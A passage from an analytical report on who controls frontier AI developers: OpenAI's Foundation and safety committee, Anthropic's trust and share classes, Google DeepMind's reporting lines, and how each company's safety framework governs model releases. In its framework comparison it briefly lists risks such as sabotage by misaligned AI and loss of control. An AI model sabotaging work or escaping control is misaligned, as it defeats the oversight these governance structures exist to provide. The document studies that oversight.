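OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. Delaware law requires PBCs to report on their public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. A public report matters more at OpenAI because the people it is supposed to benefit own no shares and can't demand information.

OpenAI hadn't published a report by early September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December. The first report may be late. The memorandum doesn't give a date for it, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, but "at least annually" most naturally means that the report was due by the end of October.

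Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover how OpenAI defines safety and security decisions, when the SSC has used its authority, what staff the SSC has, and how it learned of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI could cover all of this without revealing technical details that would help attackers. A report that described only the Foundation's grants and the number of people using ChatGPT might satisfy the wording, but it would not help readers judge whether anyone is in control.

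Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove colleagues who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-ins, so its Attorney General is evidently willing to go to court. But lawsuits come after the harm, and the attorneys general have many other companies to watch.

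### What a stock-market listing would change

When OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, it said it hadn't decided on the timing and saw advantages in staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation could appoint every director as long as it kept its Class N stock, however many ordinary shares the public bought. Stock exchanges excuse a company from some rules on independent directors when one holder has more than half the votes for its board. OpenAI Group would probably qualify for this exemption, but its promise to California that a majority of its directors would be independent would still apply.

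The Foundation's control would weaken slightly. If its stake fell to 20%, the other stockholders would need about 83% of their own shares to remove a director, down from 90% in October 2025. That would still be very hard to reach, because many small investors never vote. Public stockholders could sue more easily over how directors balance profit and mission, because the threshold for such suits is much lower at listed companies. Directors who ordered a delay would also see the share price react within hours.

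The larger risk is that the Foundation agrees to give up some of its power. Investors may pay less for shares in a company whose directors can stop a profitable release without considering investors' interests, and bankers could propose changing Class N before the sale. The Foundation owns nearly a quarter of the company, so it would gain financially from agreeing. Its directors would have to decide that the change was good for the mission, and most of them would be negotiating for both sides.

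Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. OpenAI would have to describe in its prospectus the powers of each class of stock and directors' significant dealings with the company. US rules let it keep the filing confidential until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors, so the public may not learn the answer until shortly before the sale.

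## Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has already listed on the stock market, which OpenAI is still considering. Two bodies now share control of Anthropic. A company jointly owned by seven co-founders can decide almost every general stockholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, has the right to elect four of the seven directors.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. Formally, the trust's directors can, because a majority of the board can hold back a model or dismiss the chief executive. But one of their four seats has been empty since May 2026, and the founders may be able to abolish the trust if enough employees agree.

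### How the trust got its seats

As a public benefit corporation (PBC), Anthropic must balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The founders thought this requirement was too weak by itself. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the PBC form lets directors consider harm to the public when they decide whether to release a system, but it doesn't make them directly accountable to the public, and stockholders still choose them. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect part of the board.

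*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, describes how the trust could at first elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner.

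The trustees took a while to use these rights. Jay Kreps joined the board in 2024, Reed Hastings in 2025 and Chris Liddell in February 2026. Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Liddell, but loops concluded that the trust must have, because the other seats were taken. When Vas Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026, directors chosen by the trust held a majority for the first time, with four of the seven seats. The majority lasted about five weeks, until Kreps resigned in May.

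Since then the trust's appointees have been three of the six directors. Under the charter that applied before the listing, loops found, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi can together win a vote that all three of the trust's directors oppose. The trustees could change this by filling the vacant seat.

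The trustees may need someone else's agreement to fill all four seats. Zinner notes that one of the four has an additional approval requirement in the final prospectus of November 2026. The trustees' control over that seat depends on who gives the approval and how freely they can refuse it. If the founders or executives could refuse any candidate, the trustees would control only three of the seven seats by themselves.

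### Who chooses the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, trustees have chosen new ones by majority vote, so three of the four now in office could fill the vacant fifth place. This system keeps investors from packing the trust, but outsiders also cannot easily correct a trust that has become too friendly to management. OpenAI's original nonprofit directors also chose their own successors. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and one who falls out with the others could presumably lose the position at the end of the year.

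The trustees must tell the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would usually want only independent directors there, but it excuses Anthropic because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Advance notice gives Amodei the chance to argue against, but not veto, a trustee who would help choose her supervisors.

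Trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the company's October filing, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can elect and remove their directors, give advice, and read reports on a model's risks before its release. The lawyers' post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance adds that trustees receive advance notice of certain important board actions. loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. With this notice, trustees would have time to ask their directors to intervene, or to replace directors who wouldn't.

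### Five classes of share

Anthropic sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft of its IPO filing on June 1, 2026. By August it was preparing to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. In September the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

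| Class | Main holders | General stockholder vote | Special right | Share of Anthropic's value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other stockholders | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Usually becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
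| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% | Keeps its percentage however many new shares Anthropic issues | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Companies often give their founders extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg. Founders usually lose votes as they sell their special shares, but the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes no matter how little of Anthropic the founders own.

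Each of the seven founders had about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed in October, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg reported that a founder can keep a say in the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their stake. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, so giving shares away doesn't always mean giving up their votes.

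The pledges make it harder to argue that the founders wanted control to enrich themselves, but they don't remove the financial incentive. A holding of 240 million shares was worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83, and a fifth of that is still $4 billion. The founders have sold very little so far. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), they sold 23.65 million shares between them in the listing, about 1.4% of what they had.

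### How a vote would work

If a stockholder proposed that Anthropic publish its board minutes, the founders' company could pass or block the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if every Class A holder voted the other way. The margin would normally be wider, because the founders also own Class A shares and are unlikely to vote them against their own company.

The founders' company needs a majority of its seven members, meaning four people, to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If four can't agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders decide the outcome. Suppose three founders support a motion, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60% against. Sixty percent of the Class F votes then also count against the motion, and it fails by 60% to 40%.

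If some founders left, each remaining founder would have more power. If only three remained, two of them could control 50.1% of the vote. After 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, the Class F share disappears and Class A holders have the whole general vote.

KSL reported that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Anyone who bought most of the Class A shares would need several annual elections to replace the three directors whom stockholders elect, and the trust would continue to elect the other four. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and that the trust will run it after that.

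The 50.1% doesn't apply to the directors the trust elects. The trustees can put a candidate on the board even if every founder and every Class A holder objects, apart from whatever approval the one restricted seat requires. The founders' company decides the elections for the other three seats, which now include that of Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares elected before the listing.

The founders and the trust can also block each other. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. With all four of its seats filled, the trust could stop the founders from selling Anthropic to a company that cared less about safety, as long as its directors vote together. The founders could also block such a sale if the trust's directors wanted it, and neither side would need the public's help.

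### Amazon, Google and the other owners without votes

After Anthropic's listing and an accompanying private share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to final prospectus figures cited in Zinner. Both percentages are slightly lower when they include the extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, Amazon's stake would be worth about $219 billion and Google's about $201 billion.

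Rijo reported in October that Amazon had agreed to cap its stake at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with a stake of 14.6%. The cap may measure the stake differently, or Anthropic may have changed the cap before the listing. The final prospectus is the better source for Amazon's current stake. The difference doesn't affect Amazon's voting power, because its shares carry no votes.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought about $26 billion of Class N shares in the private sale. Five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Lichtenberg reported that another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, went to Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at $83 each, and nobody could use them to vote against the founders.

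Suppliers have another source of influence, because Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power and they can set terms for providing or financing it. Google invested about $10 billion through the private sale, and Anthropic could still ask it for another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Rijo found that Google could tie funding to revenue targets. This could give Google influence over Anthropic's decisions without any votes. For example, if Anthropic held back a profitable model for six months, it might miss a target and lose access to funding while its revenue was lower.

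Anthropic is much less exposed to this after the listing than before it. By its own estimate, cited by Zinner, the company kept about $117 billion from the public and private sales. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. Its commitments over a much longer period total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It can afford a delay now, but it can't meet those later commitments without a great deal of revenue. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic, and there's no public evidence that one has.

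### Can anyone overrule the trust?

The oldest criticism of the trust is that stockholders can change it against the trustees' wishes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to a clause, described in 2023 by both Anthropic and its lawyers, that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic didn't say how large that majority had to be. If investors could reach it easily, they might never need to use the clause, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid provoking them.

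On June 1, more than five months before the listing, Gioino (2026) reported a similar argument in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, citing a Harvard Law paper that said a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

The designers defend the clause as a failsafe. Trustees choose their own successors and have no money at stake, so without the clause stockholders might have no remedy against a reckless trust. This concern is reasonable, because a trust that chose four incompetent directors could ruin a company that millions of customers depend on, and might protect humanity no better than an ordinary board.

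The lawyers also explained that Anthropic, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can enforce the trust. That probably means they can go to court if trustees break its rules, which is a normal provision for a trust with no beneficiaries. But the company and its stockholders would have little reason to sue trustees who neglected the mission in order to help Anthropic make money. OpenAI's nonprofit at least has attorneys general who can act for the public.

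loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before the listing, and found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, along with supermajorities of several classes of shares. On the charter alone, the trust looked quite secure. But loops concluded that the way to dismantle it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Protecting the Class T share does little good if stockholders can rewrite the instructions of the people who hold it.

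The Class F share changes who could use such a power. If the override depends on the general vote, outside investors can no longer succeed without the founders, since all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. The founders can't do it alone either. To reach a 75% threshold, they would need another 24.9% of the total vote, or about half of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold. If the trust agreement counts shares by ownership instead, Amazon and Google would matter again, because together they own 28% of the company.

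Mowshowitz, by contrast, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which has no value and exists only for voting. Popular AI described its role as voting on "specified protections", which could well include protections for the trust. On this reading, public investors and business partners have no say in whether the trust survives.

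Mowshowitz may well be right, but the opening summary of Anthropic's filing doesn't settle the matter. It says that Class E votes on "certain limited matters" and that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect its directors. Both phrases leave room for an override, but they don't establish that founders and employees can carry one out alone. KSL reported that Anthropic had planned for the possible end of Class T in order to keep some flexibility if circumstances change. That makes it more likely that the trust can be ended, but doesn't show who can end it. Confirming Mowshowitz's reading would require the exact list of matters on which Class E votes, the majority needed in each class, and any right the trustees have to refuse.

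If he is right, a trustee should worry most about employees. At OpenAI in 2023, staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic would have given its staff a formal way to do something similar. Employees might protect the trust, since many of them joined because of the company's mission. But they also own valuable stock, and they could quickly turn against a trust that dismissed a popular chief executive.

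The trust would still have the advantage of acting first, because directors can dismiss a chief executive at a single meeting, whereas a vote of stockholders and employees would probably take weeks. If the trust had filled its empty seat, its directors could appoint a new chief executive and explain their reasons before anyone voted on abolishing the trust. Acting first didn't save OpenAI's directors, but they didn't explain their reasons.

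### Has the trust ever opposed management?

No public record shows the trust removing a director, objecting to a release or voting against something Anthropic's executives wanted. The trustees don't publish minutes, votes or the advice they give. As loops pointed out, the trust has no duty to make public filings of its own.

In early October, two of the most important documents were also unpublished. One was the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' duties and probably the terms of any override. The other was a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed. loops thought the voting agreement might restrict which directors the trust can choose, and hoped that the listing would lead to both documents being published. If it does restrict that choice, the trustees' right to elect four directors gives them less power than it appears to.

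The creation of the Class F share is the closest thing to a public test so far. It was the largest shift of power at Anthropic since 2023, and under Delaware law the board would have had to approve the change to the charter. The trust's three directors held half the occupied seats at the time. Dario Amodei probably couldn't have broken a tie, because he stood to gain from the new share and the tie-break rule excluded conflicts of interest. The trust's directors could therefore probably have stopped the change if all three had opposed it, so at least one seems to have accepted it.

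They may have had good reasons to do so. A listed company faces investors who can demand quick profits, and a founders' voting majority protects both the founders and the trust's directors from those investors. But it also made the founders harder to oppose. Before the listing, the trust could have looked for allies among the other stockholders in a dispute with the founders. Those stockholders can no longer outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

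The trust's long vacancy is harder to defend. More than six months after Kreps resigned, the trustees still hadn't announced a replacement. They may be looking carefully for someone with the right experience, having trouble with the extra approval that one seat requires, or in no hurry because they trust the people in charge. Until they fill the vacancy, the trust's directors are one vote short of a majority in any serious board disagreement over a model.

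## Who controls Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and Alphabet owns all of Google, so nobody can buy shares in Google DeepMind alone or vote on who runs it. Its head reports to Pichai. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Page and Brin together have enough votes to replace the board. Google DeepMind has nothing like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. DeepMind's founders tried for years to put their work under a more independent structure but failed.

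### Two founders with most of the votes

| Class | Votes per share | Shares | Share of all votes | Main holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.82 billion | 41% | Public investors |
| B | 10 | 0.84 billion | 59% | Page and Brin, who own 89% of the class |
| C | None | 5.44 billion | None | Public investors and employees |

On April 6, 2026, Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Their combined 52.7% comes from about 6% of the company's shares, calculated using the Class C total in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, or somewhat more if they also own Class C shares. Alphabet's stockholders elect every director each year and can remove one without giving a reason.

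Page and Brin's voting majority is less secure than that of Anthropic's founders, because they must keep their shares to hold it. A Class B share becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner sells it. Page and Brin would lose their majority if they sold about 71 million of their 748 million Class B shares and the other Class B holders kept theirs. They also have to agree. If they voted on opposite sides, Page would need about 48% of everyone else's votes to win, and Brin about 52%.

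Other stockholders have objected to this arrangement for years. In 2026 a group of investors again proposed one vote for every share. They calculated that 98% of the Class A votes not tied to insiders had supported the idea in 2025. The proposal failed again in June, with about 31% of the total vote. Alphabet had told stockholders that the structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it pursue very large projects, including AI.

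That is close to the argument for giving Anthropic's founders a majority, and it has some force, because Page and Brin could protect an expensive safety delay from angry investors. But nothing obliges them to. Although Brin gave up his last executive title in 2019, he addressed hundreds of employees in April 2026 and urged Google DeepMind to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). The account comes from one unnamed person, and Brin may want Gemini to catch up without skipping its safety tests. Still, an employee considering whether to recommend a delay will probably remember that the second-largest holder of votes asked for speed.

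### How DeepMind lost its independence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never published a list of the board's members. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a legal agreement made at the time of the sale gave the board ultimate control over any AGI that DeepMind built. The agreement isn't public, and it is unclear whether any of it still applies.

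The founders then negotiated for a separate legal structure. One idea was a form of company common among nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In the spring of 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in May, and The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarised the story. The Journal also reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

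DeepMind's founders were in a weak bargaining position because Google already owned the whole company and was paying for its losses. They were asking Google to give up control it had bought, whereas Anthropic's later investors bought shares knowing that a trust would choose part of the board. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. The founders could threaten to leave, but the computers, the research and most of the staff would probably have stayed. Alphabet's directors would also have had to explain to stockholders why they were giving up control of research that stockholders had paid for.

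Google has since taken a stake of more than a tenth in Anthropic, another AI developer, without getting voting rights. So DeepMind's founders might have got a better deal if they had looked for investment in 2014 instead of a buyer, though few investors were then willing to fund AGI research on that scale.

A smaller experiment in outside oversight had already ended. In 2016 DeepMind's health business, which worked with British hospitals, appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who published annual reports on the business. Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb the business, and the panel was disbanded soon afterwards because its authority depended on DeepMind running its own health projects.

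In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Pichai said the combined team would "significantly accelerate our progress", according to The Verge Today's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Hassabis ran the new unit, so he gained influence inside Google just as DeepMind gave up most of its remaining independence. The merger also made any later separation much harder. DeepMind had been best known for research on games and proteins, which Google's business didn't depend on, but Google DeepMind now builds the models behind Google's main products.

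### Who approves a release?

Google DeepMind has several internal bodies with similar names, and only one clearly makes the decision to release a model.

| Body | Members | Decides or advises? | Are its conclusions public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Apparently not public | Approves model releases | Only through reports on models that Google releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Led in 2025 by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, head of responsibility | Mainly advises research and product teams | No |
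| AGI Safety Council | Led in 2025 by Shane Legg | Mainly advises on extreme risks | No |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises management and Alphabet's board | No |

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Other groups review the many applications built on those models. For Gemini 3, Google published an account of how it had tested the model for severe risks and why it judged the model safe to release. Such an account needn't reveal whether anyone on the forum disagreed, and if the forum rejected a model, outsiders might never hear of it. Google doesn't explain whether Kavukcuoglu or Pichai could overrule the forum, though they presumably could, because they run the organisation that created it. Since the forum reviews launches, a model that Google uses only internally may never come before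 it.

The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against the AI Principles, Google's published rules for its AI work. The AGI Safety Council studies the dangers of much more capable systems and recommends precautions. Both councils are largely advisory, but in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind listed them as examples of bodies that might approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability. It didn't commit to using either one.

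The AGI Futures Council is more senior, and it gives some of Alphabet's directors a regular reason to discuss AGI. Its subjects include technical safety, scientific projects, international standards and how to spread the benefits of AI. It can only make recommendations to management and Alphabet's board, and either can ignore them.

The board could stop a release, but no Alphabet committee is specifically responsible for advanced AI. In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed". Its members are Ferguson, Chávez and Washington, who also make up the Audit Committee. The new committee met once in 2025, having existed for less than three months. The Audit Committee met 13 times that year.

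Investors including the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet in 2026 to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter. They complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' formal duties in October 2025. The request failed after the board opposed it, arguing that the full board already discusses AI regularly and that the directors' technical knowledge made a specific rule unnecessary.

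Alphabet's board is right that AI is too important to the company to leave to three directors. The board could keep AI strategy for itself and still give a committee a written duty to review dangerous models. That committee would have to ask about them, whereas ten directors with a general duty can each assume that someone else has.

OpenAI's safety committee is internal too, but California can sue to enforce OpenAI's promises about it. Google can merge, rename or close any of Google DeepMind's councils without asking anyone outside the company.

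### Pichai takes direct charge

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and became its chair. In a memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally". Pichai said they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI.

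9to5Google (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu's new job covers Gemini development, frontier research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers. He is therefore responsible both for building models and for products that depend on those models being ready on time. Altman and Amodei have the same conflict, but each answers to a board that an outside body at least partly chooses. Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, who also needs the models for the rest of Google.

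The change was partly a formality. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu a senior vice president and Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, reporting directly to him. Kavukcuoglu also still reported to Hassabis then, but Constantin noted that he no longer does. In Constantin's summary of Google's account, Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for a year because he preferred science. Constantin also mentions another account, in which Hassabis had demanded and won more control after a failure of Google's image generation in 2024. If that is true, a dislike of management doesn't fully explain why he gave up that control.

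Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle moved power back to Mountain View, Google's headquarters, and pulled DeepMind closer to the rest of the company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that some saw a loss of influence in the change of title alone, since a senior vice president now runs the unit instead of a chief executive. But it also reports that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases, and that a source described him as good at handling Google's internal politics, so he may get more of what DeepMind wants from the rest of the company.

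Hassabis's loss of standing probably matters more than the title. His resignation over an unsafe release would have been a disaster for Google, and that risk gave Google DeepMind some protection that wasn't written in any legal document. He can still resign as chair, but he no longer runs the launches he might resign over.

Kavukcuoglu told staff in a memo that the mission "does not change", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He also wrote that his main concern was the plan for Gemini and that the unit had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai called for faster work in his own memo. Leaders of a company that has fallen behind usually say such things, and neither man proposed weaker safety checks. But the change was clearly meant to get better models out sooner.

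### Moving 90 people to global affairs

Later in August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team had about 90 people and was due to move in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

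The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, some members feared they would lose their independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused.

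Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Google moved people who test for some of the worst dangers out of Google DeepMind, but it did not remove all safety work from the unit. Teams that work on model behaviour, privacy and security stayed, and the people who moved were to keep their access to the unit's computing resources.

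Google gave the opposite reason in April 2024, when it moved its research division's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). If being close to the developers helped in 2024, Google should explain why it matters less now that the models are more capable.

Global affairs previously housed Google's Responsible Innovation team, which OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* calls the company's primary internal AI ethics watchdog. The team lost its leader in early 2024, and Google began restructuring it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

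There is a reasonable case for moving testers away from the people who build the models, because a tester who reports to Kavukcuoglu might hesitate to delay his launch. Banks separate risk managers from traders for the same reason, but the risk managers still need to see the traders' positions, and they shouldn't report to the people who defend the bank's reputation. Similarly, a lobbyist telling a government that Gemini is safe would not welcome a colleague's finding that it isn't.

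Whether the move does harm depends on rules that Google could publish. It would be most useful to know whether the team sees models before release, whether it can take a concern directly to the Launch Review forum or to Alphabet's directors, and who can stop it from publishing research. The move may also affect the Responsibility and Safety Council, since one of its leaders in 2025 was the head of responsibility. If the council's experts now work in another division, it may be harder for the council to examine projects early.

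### A rich parent without an outside guardian

Google DeepMind lacks independence, but in return it doesn't have to persuade investors to keep funding it. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and can pay for years of research such as AlphaFold before anyone knows whether it will earn money. Google also designs its own AI chips and owns the data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors and suppliers, so a long wait for research to earn money is riskier for them.

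By August 2026, there was no sign that the delay of its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had endangered Google DeepMind's funding. A similar delay might have put a smaller company in serious trouble. Company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the reason for the delay, and nobody suggested that Google was holding the model back for safety. Google's leaders responded by reorganising the unit to speed it up.

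Belonging to a rich parent company also puts commercial pressure on Google DeepMind. Chatbots threaten Google Search, which has paid for much of Google's AI research, so Google needs good models to protect that business as well as to build a new one. Alphabet also needs investors when it raises money by selling new shares, though such sales pose little risk to Page and Brin's control. When it offered shares in 2026, the Class B holders stood to lose only about a tenth of a percentage point of the vote.

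The larger weakness is that Google DeepMind's mission has no legal protection, because Alphabet is an ordinary corporation. Google can also change its AI Principles by itself, and says it updated them in 2025. It doesn't have to notify any state of such a change, and no trustee can replace a director who supports it.

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, which exist for the rare occasion when the people in charge want to release something they shouldn't. At Google, the decision would then rest with those same managers, a board with many other concerns, and two founders, Page and Brin, who have promised nothing about AI safety. If the founders sold enough of their shares, ordinary stockholders would have the deciding votes, and they have no duty to the mission either. This difference may have mattered little so far, since there is little public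 evidence that OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust has changed a major decision.

Alphabet could create a safety overseer for Google DeepMind without selling the company or giving up its profits. It could add AI safety specialists to its board, let a committee of directors halt a release, and promise a government not to weaken the committee without notice. OpenAI accepted similar terms to get permission for its reorganisation. Alphabet needs no such permission, so it would have to adopt the terms voluntarily. Page and Brin have enough votes to choose directors who would do so.

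## What rules decide whether a model may be released?

The executives who decide most releases are supposed to follow their company's safety framework. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

The frameworks share a basic design. A company chooses a few ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, defines a capability threshold for each, and promises stronger protection once a model crosses one. The company therefore doesn't have to build safeguards against abilities that its models don't have. But the design works only if the company detects the ability in time and has promised a useful response.

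| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; loss of control, including automated AI research |
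| Capability thresholds | High and Critical for each risk | Four, two of them for weapons | Critical Capability Levels for each risk, plus a newer set called TCLs |
| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Anthropic carries out its listed plans and explains the remaining risk in a Risk Report | Stronger security, and a written safety case before general release |
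| Who judges the evidence | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Anthropic's staff, plus an outside reviewer for the most capable models | Google's staff, with some outside testing |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or someone he names, subject to the SSC | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's Launch Review forum |
| Internal deployment covered? | Yes | Yes | Partly, mainly for models that could automate AI research |
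| Who can change the rules | OpenAI's leadership | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Google |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model's capability as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open new ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the most precise threshold, which covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally tripled in a year, their combined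 effect would grow ninefold, and a doubling would require growth of about 81-fold in a year. Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force until February 2026, that officer and the chief executive had the final say on releases, and the board approved changes to the policy. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the current version as similar.

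Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the widest range of risks. In 2025 Google added manipulation, the risk that someone could misuse a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In April 2026 Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to deal with insiders and well-funded groups. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that revision, called it an improvement overall but found its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

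All three companies mostly judge their own evidence, and they haven't agreed on how strong it must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe and admits that developers may disagree about what counts as one. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for the same model and make opposite decisions about releasing it.

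### The same hacking model at each company

Suppose a model near the end of training can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

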